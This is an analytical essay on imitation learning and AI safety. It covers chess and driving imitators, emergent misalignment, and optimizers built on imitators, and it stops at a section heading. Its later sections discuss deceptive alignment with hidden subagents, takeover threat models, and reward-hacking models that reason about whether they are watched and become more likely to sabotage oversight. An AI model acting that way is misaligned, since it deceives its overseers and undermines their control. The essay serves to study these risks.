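Online chess players make millions of mistakes a day, and the website Lichess records them along with the players' ratings. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) trained nine versions of the original Maia chess model, each on 12 million games between players in a different rating band, from 1100 to 1900. It measured how often each version's first choice was the move a person had played. The test left out the opening moves, which many players memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

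The researchers gave the same test to Leela Chess Zero at different stages of training and to Stockfish with different limits on how many moves ahead it could look.

| Program | Best match rate | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |
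| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, late in training | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish looking 1 move ahead | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish looking 5 moves ahead | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish looking 15 moves ahead | 41.1% | 1900 |

Chess websites commonly limit how far an engine such as Stockfish looks ahead to give weaker players a fair game. The limit makes Stockfish lose more often, but not play like a weak person. Even the most limited version matched strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. A program can therefore win as often as a 1200-rated player while making quite different mistakes, just as a classifier can be as accurate as a person but misclassify different pictures.

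When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search through possible continuations before choosing a move, it matched human moves less often, by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Later programs match people more often. Monroe and colleagues report scores on a shared test of 884,049 positions from fast games: 51.6% for the original Maia, 52.0% for Maia-2, 55.9% for a program called Allie, and 57.1% for their own Maia-3. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, scores 53.7%, better than Maia-2.

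A program can match human moves more often than another human would, so its match rate doesn't directly measure how human it is. Suppose 60% of players in some position would castle and 40% would push a pawn. A program that always castles matches a random player 60% of the time, but two random players match each other only 52% of the time. The program's rate is higher because it always picks the most popular move. The highest possible match rate isn't known exactly, but *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that it is far below 100% for amateur games, since even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

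*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes online games in which the strength of the chess AI Allie differed from its human opponents' by an average of 49 rating points, which corresponds to scoring about 57% or 43% instead of 50%. One player liked that Allie "makes human mistakes." This is encouraging, but opponents would probably overlook an odd move that wasn't obviously bad.

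### Blunders

Most of the moves in these tests are sensible, so a program could score well without learning much about human errors. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore sorted the moves by quality, using Stockfish to estimate how much each one reduced the player's chance of winning. They called a move a *blunder* if it reduced that chance by at least 10 percentage points. All the programs were worse at predicting bad moves than good ones. But almost every version of Maia predicted blunders better than every version of Leela did, so Maia had learned something about how people go wrong.

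*Maia-2* (2024) explains why bad chess moves are harder to predict than good ones. Players try to avoid bad moves, so the bad moves they do make are more random than their good ones. For example, a position may have one obvious good move and a dozen bad ones.

*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) describes a chess imitator that "systematically" underpredicts blunders, and calls this a limitation of all earlier human chess models too. The paper's explanation is that blunders are rare and so carry little weight in the loss. But rarity alone doesn't make a probability wrong. Suppose 20% of players blunder in a position, split equally among five different blunders. A perfect imitator gives each blunder a probability of 4%. If it always plays its most likely move, it plays the good move that the other 80% choose, and never blunders there.

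Greedy decoding of text has the same effect. If the program instead sampled moves according to its probabilities, it would blunder again, and it would do so at the human rate if those probabilities were right. We can't tell whether they are right by counting only the program's first choices.

A program that makes too few human mistakes is an inexact copy, but it needn't be making non-human ones. To find non-human mistakes, researchers would need positions that many people have faced, so that they could check whether the program plays moves almost nobody chose. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected positions that hundreds of players had reached, but used them to predict where a large share of players would blunder. Kumar S says that when Otter's first choice is wrong, it is typically a reasonable alternative, and the player's actual move is among Otter's five most probable moves 91% of the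 time. Neither the claim nor the 91% figure measures how often Otter would play a move that no person would.

### What the imitator doesn't know about the player

Some of the gap between imitators and people comes from missing information. A player with five seconds left moves differently from one with five minutes, but Maia-2 isn't given the clock or the earlier moves. Kumar S trained three versions of Otter to measure the effect. The version given only the position and the players' ratings matched 47.6% of the players' moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9%, and also adding the clock and time limits raised it to 55.2%. The gains were similar for weak and strong players.

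*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports a similar result with a larger model that is also given clock information. The model beat Maia-3 by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 points when players were in severe time trouble. When the researchers shuffled the changing time information among positions, 4.3 of those 4.9 points disappeared. The comparison is a little unfair to Maia-3, whose training data excluded positions after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds. This exclusion also shows how an everyday circumstance like a low clock can take an imitator outside its training data.

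Imitating one particular person is harder still. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), training Maia-2 further on individual players' games raised its average accuracy by only 0.5%. *Matilda* (2026) describes earlier work that gained 4 to 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games per player. With about 1,000 games, the general model was often better than the personalized one. This matters for proposals to imitate a particular trustworthy person, because most people leave far fewer recorded decisions than a keen chess player.

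### The same mistake for a different reason

A beginner who leaves a queen where the opponent can take it often hasn't seen the threat. *Playing Dumb* investigates whether Maia-2 blunders for the same reason. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity.

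The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and this hardly changed with the rating setting, so the model still represented the threat when it played like someone who had missed it. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal activity into a move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions they had not used for retraining.

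They retrained a separate last layer for each concept, and each one did much less well on other concepts, so Maia-2 isn't simply an expert in disguise. But its weak play greatly understates what a small change can bring out. This bears on the hope that imitators inherit human inability. If a model learns from people of all levels, its imitation of a weak player may not share the weak player's limits. (Maia-2's training data does include strong players' games, so none of this shows abilities beyond those of the people it learned from.)

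### Is imitation harder than surpassing?

Chess can be used to test Yudkowsky's 2018 claim that imitating a performance exactly is generally harder than surpassing it. He expected that an AI able to pass a strict enough Turing test would probably have to be smarter than any person on Earth, because it would need all the human abilities on display as well as its own.

The history of chess gives him limited support. Programs had clearly surpassed the best players by 2005, but in 2020 the strongest engines still matched fewer than half of ordinary players' moves. The dates are weak evidence because for decades most engineers were trying to win and few to imitate. The match rates are better evidence, since they show that surpassing people doesn't automatically produce a good imitation of them. However, Maia imitated people better than Stockfish without looking ahead, so a fairly good imitation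 doesn't require superior play.

Yudkowsky's example was imitating the Go master Shusaku. *Matilda* describes a network in the Go program KataGo that predicts human moves for a given playing strength and era. Copying the typical play of Shusaku's time is a step toward imitating him, but it is much easier than fooling someone who has studied his games.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, extended the argument to language models. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that sees the large number first has to factor it to predict what comes next. Perfect prediction can therefore require far more ability than the writer had. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to mistakes. An actress who correctly guesses which errors someone will make, and then performs them,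 isn't as error-prone as that person, and Maia-2 at its lowest setting behaves rather like her.

Christiano agreed that a language model could become much smarter than people in the limit, but doubted that we can infer much about real models from the difficulty of perfect prediction, since real models are nowhere near perfect. He compared prediction to rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, but anyone can win a third of the time by guessing. He also thought that a model might get much of its ability by copying useful steps of human reasoning, which would work for the model for the same reasons they work for people.

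Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, objected in the same discussion that a model has limited resources and won't use them to predict every mistake. He argued that the easiest way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them, so in those cases the model might come to think somewhat like the person. Predicting random errors, he said, is more like predicting lottery numbers.

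Kulveit's distinction fits the chess results, where imitators learn some of the patterns in human blunders but can't predict most individual ones. It also weakens the argument that good imitation needs superhuman ability. An imitator only has to make random mistakes as often as people do, which requires much less information than predicting each one.

Yudkowsky's claim therefore looks right for exact imitation, at least in chess, but it is less informative about approximate imitation, which is all that developers can expect. Language models could already write much as people do when GPT-4 was, in Yudkowsky's words, "still not as smart as a human in many ways." Developers got useful but inexact imitation first, so they have had to deal with its errors.

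### Imitating people in psychology experiments

Chess involves one kind of decision, but in *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) aimed for a model that predicts human choices across many psychology experiments. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, further on Psych-101, a collection of choices people made in such experiments.

One of these is the *two-step task*. A player picks one of two options, each of which usually leads to a particular second choice, and then picks again for a possible reward. Some people tend to repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Others plan, taking into account whether they reached the reward by the usual route. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports an imitation loss of 0.51 for Centaur on this task, which means it typically assigned about 60% probability to the person's actual choice. Guessing between two options would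 give 50% and a loss of 0.69.

Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play the task by itself, with its own earlier choices as input. This is a harder test because small errors could have accumulated. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Centaur's simulated players split into planners and repeaters, with some in between, in roughly the same proportions as people. Centaur reproduced the overall pattern of people's imperfect play, but this is a weaker kind of match than error consistency, because two groups with the same mix of strategies can still make different mistakes on particular turns.

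*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without modeling cognition. Centaur contains no account of how people reach their choices, and such a model could probably fit any sufficiently regular data, whether or not people produced it. The paper anticipates the reply that predicting people without such an account is an achievement in itself.

That reply is reasonable if an imitator only needs to act like a person in familiar experiments. The objection matters more when the experiment changes. If new instructions told players to collect as few rewards as possible, people would change their behavior immediately. But a model that had only learned the usual pattern of choices might carry on as before, like the robot that reached for a bottle that was no longer there. Testing the model on new participants in the same experiment wouldn't reveal this.

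### Cars that learn from drivers

Driving is much harder to judge than chess. Some companies say their driving software learns from recordings of human drivers, but they don't publish the full training mix. The software might also rely on simulated driving, reinforcement learning or hand-written rules. If a car does something strange, outsiders usually can't tell whether it copied human drivers badly or got the behavior from another source.

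Regulators' records don't show how closely the software's mistakes match human ones either, because a crash report describes what one car did, not what a hundred human drivers would have done at the same spot. Running a red light is dangerous, but people do it every day. Stopping at a red light and then driving off before it changes would seem stranger, although a distracted driver might do that too. To calculate error consistency, researchers would have to put people and the software through the same situations and record which ones each got wrong, including the many near misses that never lead to a report.

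## Can imitation errors add up to a catastrophe?

A single wrong act can cause a fatal car crash, but a takeover would require many competent acts that all serve the same end. Whether imitation errors could combine in that way depends mainly on whether they share a cause, which average error rates don't measure.

### Why blunders rarely add up

Suppose a catastrophe requires five particular errors in one run, and the imitator makes each of them with probability one in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the probability of all five is 0.001^5, or 10^-15. Over a billion runs, the chance of even one catastrophe would be about one in a million.

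This calculation probably overstates the danger, because most non-human errors would be useless to anyone trying to take over the world. For example, a robot that grasps the air where a bottle used to be has made a non-human error, but the error doesn't help it seize power. If an imitator makes some error at each step with probability one in a thousand, and only one in a thousand of those errors is the one the plan needs, the probability of making all five needed errors falls to 10^-30. Even when one error leads to another, the imitator usually becomes less competent at everything, including causing harm.

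Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, made a related point in a December 2025 talk, speaking only for himself. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that AIs built with current methods will have strange, alien drives and that this will lead to disaster. Carlsmith finds the strangeness plausible, but he says it implies only that AIs will behave oddly on some unfamiliar inputs. For a disaster to follow, the odd behavior must also occur on the inputs that matter and take a catastrophic form. He compares AIs to image classifiers, which can mistake an altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus but still handle many new pictures reasonably well.

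A member of the audience objected that an image classifier doesn't search through possible actions. An AI that does search may find the rare options on which its judgment is worst. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry about how AIs will behave in new situations. (The next section considers what happens when an optimizer searches using an imitator.)

### What a shared cause changes

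If one cause produces all five wrong acts, the probability of all five can be as high as the error rate for each act, which is still one in a thousand. At that rate, a billion runs would produce about a million catastrophes.

| Wrong acts needed | Expected catastrophes in a billion runs, independent errors | Maximum with one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
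| 3 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

If one wrong act is enough to cause a catastrophe, independence between errors offers no protection. When a plan needs several wrong acts, independence makes it much less likely to be completed, but a rare shared cause can undo much of that protection even if most errors are independent. Suppose a shared cause is present in one run in 10,000 and makes each wrong act happen half the time. It accounts for 5% of the errors at each step, yet it makes all five acts of a five-act plan occur together in about three runs per million.

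A much rarer cause could still matter. If a cause always produces all five acts, we should expect one catastrophe even if the cause is present in only one run in a billion. It would then account for a millionth of the errors at each step, too few for any practical measurement of the error rate to reveal it.

Imitators make errors that share a cause. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so all the copies misclassify the same pictures. But such errors can add up to a takeover only if their shared cause produces *different* acts that serve the same end, which is roughly what a goal does. When Gemini wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times, its errors were closely connected but accomplished nothing.

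The dispute is therefore mostly about whether an imitator could acquire a goal that no demonstrator had. Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments for catastrophe. In most of them, some part of the network takes control of the imitator's behavior for its own purposes.

### Planning without human limits

People plan, so a network that learns to imitate their decisions may learn to plan as well. The AI researcher David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, based an objection on this:

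1. A flexible model that prefers simple explanations should learn a good approximation of the process behind human decisions, which includes planning.
2. It probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It may therefore plan toward something people don't want. Such a planner is likely to be dangerous, because it would probably seek things that help with almost any goal, such as money or control.

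For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, but the AI might learn to plan the same way with no time limit. This could be a dangerous shared cause of errors, since all of the AI's acts would serve one plan.

The unlimited planner has a shorter description because it leaves out the limit, so a learner that gives shorter descriptions more initial weight starts by rating it more plausible. Suppose the limit takes 20 bits to describe, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial weight. The unlimited planner then starts out about a million times more plausible. Suppose also that whenever the two planners' predictions differ, the limited one assigns twice as much probability to what the person did. Twenty such decisions cancel the unlimited planner's advantage, and another forty make the limited planner about a trillion times more plausible.

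Cohen and Hutter in effect reply that such decisions are everywhere. They take the objection to be about *optimal* planning, which would typically involve gaining control over humanity to make sure the goal is met. They note that no person has ever behaved that way, even when trying very hard, as people do when they agonize for hours over the wording of a paper or manufacture ever smaller chips. In their view, the objection confuses competence that looks enough like human effort to fit the recordings with competence that involves seizing control. They also argue that if the right explanation is only a small change away from the wrong one, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change.

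This is a strong reply to the idea that an imitator would take over the world to write a better email, because almost every recorded decision is evidence against it. The reply is weaker against Krueger's own example, because an imitator can lack one human limit and still be far from optimal. If most recorded tasks take an hour, a planner that looks a week ahead and one that looks ten years ahead may nearly always choose the same action. Only long, high-stakes tasks would distinguish them, and the recordings may contain very few of those, so the learner might never see the twenty decisions it needs in the calculation above.

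The order in which a network learns could also matter, because it might learn to plan in general before it learns how people limit their plans. This is more worrying in DAgger, where a partly trained model acts, than in plain behavior cloning, where the model doesn't act during training.

Krueger listed several reasons to doubt his argument. "Mistakes in imitating the human may be relatively harmless," he wrote, and the approximation may be good enough. Developers might also be able to use a type of model that doesn't plan. He had "a significant amount of uncertainty" about how much the problem matters. These doubts seem right for most of the errors in this report, such as gibberish and odd chess moves. But a planner with a missing limit could approximate a human very well on average and still be dangerous.

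### An agent hidden inside the imitator

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitators:

1. Training produces a network that contains a *subagent*, a part that plans toward a goal of its own.
2. The subagent believes that it is part of a program running on Earth. It also believes that training will change it if the network imitates people badly, and that its choices will affect the world after release.
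3. During training, it makes the network imitate people well, so that its goal survives.
4. After release, it pursues the goal.

Such a network could have the same loss as an honest imitator, so a low loss would not rule it out.

Cohen and Hutter first point out that the examples in the 2019 work involve reinforcement learning, and that its claim was only that deception could happen. Hubinger has said that the argument applies to any kind of machine learning, but Cohen and Hutter don't think examples from one algorithm are good evidence about another.

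Cohen and Hutter then question the subagent's beliefs, a reply they develop more fully against a 2008 argument from Yudkowsky. He suggested that accurate prediction might require part of a system to decide what to think about, and that this part might seek control of the world to predict better. Cohen and Hutter distinguish between knowing about Earth and believing that one's own choices can change it. A subagent needs to know about Earth to predict people, but during training its choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation. The simplest explanation is that its choices affect only the computation, so the subagent has no reason to plan beyond it.

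This works well for a model that learns only from fixed recordings, but it is more doubtful when the model's outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a model that sends messages receives replies, and one that writes programs sees the results. A belief that its choices change the outside world would then help explain what it observes. The same can happen during training if engineers use a method like DAgger.

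Their last reply is that training would gradually remove the subagent. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve the predictions of the part of the network that works out what people would do. "A rock could do that," they write. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something simpler that always approves, or use its parameters for something more helpful. They say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. It becomes more complicated if the subagent shares parameters with the part that imitates people.

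The subagent might also wear away slowly. Training changes a parameter only to the extent that the change affects the loss. Suppose the subagent's approval works like a dimmer switch that is 99.995% of the way on. With the S-shaped function that networks often use for this, the same adjustment moves the switch about 5,000 times less than at the halfway point, so training would have little direct effect on the subagent. The argument is more convincing as a reason the subagent wouldn't develop at all, since a part that only approves predictions does nothing to improve them.

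Two of the other arguments also try to explain how errors could be directed:

- In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan isn't the same as carrying it out. If a network simulates someone planning to order computer parts by email, no emails are sent. This is less reassuring when software automatically executes what the network writes, although the plan would still be the kind a human makes.
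- In 2016, Christiano suggested that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings in another universe are generating its data. The beings would match human behavior until a crucial moment, then insert a mistake that gave them influence over our world. He thought this was possible, not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world at random from a set of worlds worth influencing. A hypothesis that picks from the same set without the beings would be simpler and explain the data equally well.

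(The sixth argument concerns stories about AI takeovers, which the first section discussed.)

Most of these replies depend on judgments about which explanation would be simpler for a learning algorithm. The judgments are plausible, but Cohen and Hutter support them with reasoning rather than experiments on trained networks. They conclude that the risk of extinction from imitators is small, but do not show that it is zero.

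### Where driving errors occur

Imitation errors could cause a catastrophe even without a hidden planner, because some catastrophes require only one act. Dangerous situations are often rare in the recordings, and an imitator with a low average error can still do very badly in rare situations, as an earlier section showed. Whether it actually does is an empirical question.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), most of them at the self-driving car company Waymo, studied this in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, using recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They divided the recordings into ten-second scenarios. Because rarity was hard to measure, they ranked the scenarios by difficulty, which they expected to correlate with rarity. To estimate difficulty, they used a separate model that predicted whether one of Waymo's own driving programs would have a collision or near miss in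 each scenario.

They then put several learned drivers into simulations of these scenarios. The table shows how often each driver collided with something or left the road. Except where noted, the drivers trained on the full dataset.

| Driver | All scenarios | Hardest 50% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 4.35% | 5.14% | 6.72% | 9.74% |
| Behavior cloning, trained only on hard scenarios | 3.64% | 2.71% | 3.45% | 5.79% |
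| Imitation with practice in simulation | 2.48% | 3.40% | 4.22% | 7.28% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 3.35% | 2.64% | 2.88% | 3.72% |

The first driver failed about 2.2 times as often in the hardest 1% of scenarios as it did overall. Errors were more common where driving was dangerous, but most happened elsewhere. These rates imply that the hardest 1% of scenarios accounted for only about 2% of all failures and the hardest 10% for about 15%, though these shares are approximate because the hard scenarios came from a separate set of recordings. The driver's average failure rate of 4.35% was high enough for it to have failed in every one of the hardest 1%, so its errors were far less concentrated than they could have been.

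One scenario in a hundred is still fairly common. The test set for the hardest 1% contained about 1,200 scenarios, too few to show what happens in a situation that comes up once in a million.

The training data also mattered. When the behavior cloning driver trained only on the hardest 10% of scenarios, its failure rate on the hardest 1% fell from 9.74% to 5.79%. Training on only the hardest 1% helped less, with a failure rate of 7.66%, probably because there were too few examples. The driver that also learned from rewards did better on hard scenarios because its reward explicitly penalized getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. Imitation training has no such penalty, so a driver that clips another car by a few centimeters may have a very low loss.

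A failure in these tests isn't necessarily a non-human error. People crash too, and the simulation caused some of the collisions. The other cars repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react, so they could hit a driver from behind if it slowed more than the original driver had. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the driver that practiced in simulation and attributed 6 to this problem. Another 16 were minor side collisions.

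### Bad advice that spreads

These driving results concern separate accidents, so they don't show whether an imitator's errors can serve a common end. Language models provide better evidence. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in many other settings. They trained versions of GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice had no such effect.

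To find the cause, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a network's internal activity into features. They compared the features before and after training, then strengthened or weakened individual ones. A feature they called the "toxic persona" had the greatest influence. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

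Their explanation is that a language model learns many characters from its training text, including bad ones. A bad character makes bad car advice more probable, so bringing that character out lowers the loss on the new examples. But the same character also changes the model's answers on other subjects, such as banks and counterfeiting. In this example, a shared cause makes many different answers worse in a similar way.

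Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four smaller models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, thirty times each. A grading model judged 0.42% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers misaligned when it had been trained on good medical advice, compared with 22.9% when it had been trained on subtly harmful medical advice. If we treat the answers as independent, the chance of five misaligned answers in a row rises from about 1 in 800 billion to about 1 in 1,600. Five malicious answers don't make a working plan, but they come closer to serving a common aim than gibberish does.

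Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment that follows narrow training as broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before that training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterward, which offers some hope of finding the vulnerable areas in advance.

Producing the effect usually takes a lot of bad data. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a model became misaligned when about 25% of its health advice was wrong, or 75% of its code was insecure. But the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. A shared cause can therefore be present before ordinary tests detect any errors. The effect was easy to reverse. A little over a hundred examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure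 code had caused.

In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately taught the model something bad. The results show that a language model's errors can share a cause of this kind, but they don't show that ordinary imitation errors often do.

### Human villains or non-human errors?

If these models are behaving like human villains, their answers may be faithful copies of bad human behavior, which better imitation wouldn't remove.

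There is good evidence that the material comes from people. The toxic persona feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it makes GPT-4o sound comically evil. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in their models. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic or cynical writing.

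They then turned the human-written documents they had found into pairs of questions and answers, and trained models on them. If exposure to villains were enough to cause misalignment, this training should have caused it. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, training on those pairs produced misalignment rates of up to 10.42%, with less than 10% incoherence.

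The subject matter still made a difference, since new questions and answers based on random documents produced a rate of only 3.96% in the same model with the same settings. Vetter and colleagues don't know whether the machine-written versions worked better because of their format or their wording. One interpretation they offer is that the villain already exists in the model, and the new examples only connect it to the role of assistant.

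Wang and colleagues also had little success with human-written data, which caused broad misalignment only when the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. These failures don't show that the malicious answers are non-human, because the documents might have been a poor format for training an assistant.

The individual answers are mostly things a human villain might say. The jump from one subject to another is stranger, since a mechanic who gives bad advice about brakes doesn't usually recommend robbing a bank too. But Wang and colleagues generated the training examples by telling GPT-4o to answer incorrectly, so in this part of the training the model was imitating another language model. GPT-4o would have followed the same instruction on other subjects, so learning to give wrong answers on every subject is partly accurate imitation. Recommending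 crimes goes further than answering incorrectly, and seems to come from the character.

An AI that imitates a villain may have no working plan for controlling humanity, since no human villain has had one. But it would have a harmful aim, so Cohen and Hutter's argument for safety would depend mostly on the AI's lack of ability.

### Why agents trained with rewards don't settle the question

If an AI agent breaks rules competently over many steps, that doesn't prove that imitation errors can combine into coordinated behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes today's leading language models as reinforcement learning agents, so the agent may have learned that coordination from rewards. Good behavior is equally hard to interpret, because further training might have removed errors that the base model would still make.

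In his talk, Carlsmith quotes an OpenAI model's reasoning about whether to cheat on a reinforcement learning task. The reasoning repeatedly includes phrases like "they parted disclaim marinade," which no person would write, but it also includes passages about whether anyone is watching. We can't tell from the transcript alone how much of the strange wording or the apparent purpose comes from imitation and how much from rewards.

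Rewards and imitation can also work together. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. Some of the resulting models became broadly misaligned, and their written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that the training may have drawn on something the model had already learned. If so, the model learned the persona through imitation, and the rewards made it more likely to appear. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

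Researchers could study imitation itself by giving the same tasks to a base model and the agent built from it. They would need to record how many errors occurred and which ones occurred in the same run. Suppose an agent breaks a rule 20 times in 1,000 runs. If the violations are independent, almost all should occur in different runs. If all 20 occur in two runs, they probably share a cause. That cause might only be an early mistake that led to the others, so the researchers would also have to check whether the violations served the same end.

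## What happens when an optimizer is built on top of an imitator?

Independent errors almost never combine to cause a catastrophe when nothing selects for them. But developers often generate outputs with an imitator and then favor the ones that score best. If an error scores well, this selection can make it common and can combine errors that would otherwise have occurred in separate runs.

### Choosing the best of many samples

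The simplest way to do this is *best-of-n sampling*. The imitator produces n outputs, a reward function scores them, and the system uses the one with the highest score. Suppose the imitator takes some bad action with probability p. The system can choose that action only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^n

which is at most n × p. If p is one in a million and n is 1,000, the chance is about one in a thousand. Over a million decisions, the imitator alone would take the bad action about once, and the system could take it about 1,000 times.

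The system reaches this maximum only if the bad action outscores everything else. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that the system chooses a particular output, assuming no two outputs have the same score:

F^n − G^n

Here F is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than this output, and G is the chance that it scores lower. If half the imitator's samples score higher than the bad action, best-of-1,000 almost never picks it. Selection therefore removes errors that score badly and makes errors that score better than good answers more common.

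Selection by a reward function changes the earlier calculation about a plan that needs five independent errors, each with a probability of one in a thousand. Without selection, all five occur together once in 10^15 runs. If the reward function gives each error the top score at its step, it becomes a shared cause of all five. Best-of-1,000 sampling then picks each error 63% of the time, and all five occur in about 10% of runs.

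The KL divergence hardly reflects the danger. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence of best-of-n sampling from the imitator is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that other researchers had treated as the exact value. For n = 1,000, this bound is 5.9 nats for a whole output, or 0.006 nats per token in a 1,000-token answer. The effect can also persist after the selection, because some developers, including Meta with Llama 2, train the model further on the winning samples.

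### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a milder optimizer called a *quantilizer*. It ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as an imitator's predictions of what people would do (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

An action's probability rises from p to p/q if it is in the top fraction, falls to zero if it is outside, and ends up in between if it is on the boundary. The quantilizer therefore multiplies the probability of any bad action by at most 1/q. If q is one in a thousand, an action with a probability of one in a million rises to at most one in a thousand, the same limit as for best-of-1,000.

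The limit also covers harms that nobody thought to include in the utility function. If these harms average k under the base distribution, they average at most k/q under the quantilizer. *when to use quantilization* describes Taylor's proof that quantilizing gives the highest expected utility of any method that never multiplies an action's probability by more than 1/q.

The guarantee has several weaknesses:

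- It assumes that the hidden effects are only costs. If they can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, quantilizing might discard actions with large hidden benefits, and only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.
- MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A quantilizer that picks each of five steps separately from the top tenth can make a particular sequence 100,000 times as likely. If it ranked whole plans instead, the factor would be at most 10. *quantilal control for finite mdps* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm.
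- The limit is relative to the base distribution. If people never take a catastrophic action but the imitator sometimes does, the quantilizer multiplies the imitator's rate. To keep the action below one in a billion with q at 1%, developers would need an imitator that takes it less than once in 100 billion decisions.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers of language models usually don't stop at selecting samples. They also use reinforcement learning with the KL penalty mentioned earlier. The agent's objective is

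average reward − β × KL(agent, base model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes this objective:

agent's probability of an output = base model's probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, in which the base model supplies the prior and the reward acts as the evidence.

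Suppose the base model produces a particular bad output with a probability of one in a million, and that output's reward is 1 point higher than every other output's. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the bad output's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so its probability becomes 2.2%. Halving β to 0.05 squares the factor to e^20, or about 485 million, and the agent produces the bad output 99.8% of the time.

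Under the formula, any output with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under the agent, because the penalty uses the stricter direction of KL divergence. If the base model copied people exactly, the agent could make rare human acts common, but it could not do anything people never do.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Real base models are inexact copies, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, examines how much of the protection survives. In its Proposition 1, the human demonstrator's coin never lands heads, the imitator's coin lands heads with probability ε/2, where ε is any number between 0 and 1, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. KL(human, imitator) is then less than ε, and KL(agent, imitator) is zero. But KL(agent, human) is infinite, as it was for the imitator with one catastrophic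 action in a million.

An optimizer can therefore be close to an imitator that is close to a human without being close to the human itself. Reducing ε helps only if it reaches exactly zero.

The agent in this example is no more dangerous than the imitator it copies. Theorem 1 is more worrying because it concerns an agent that seeks out the imitator's errors.

### Why new situations leave room for the optimizer

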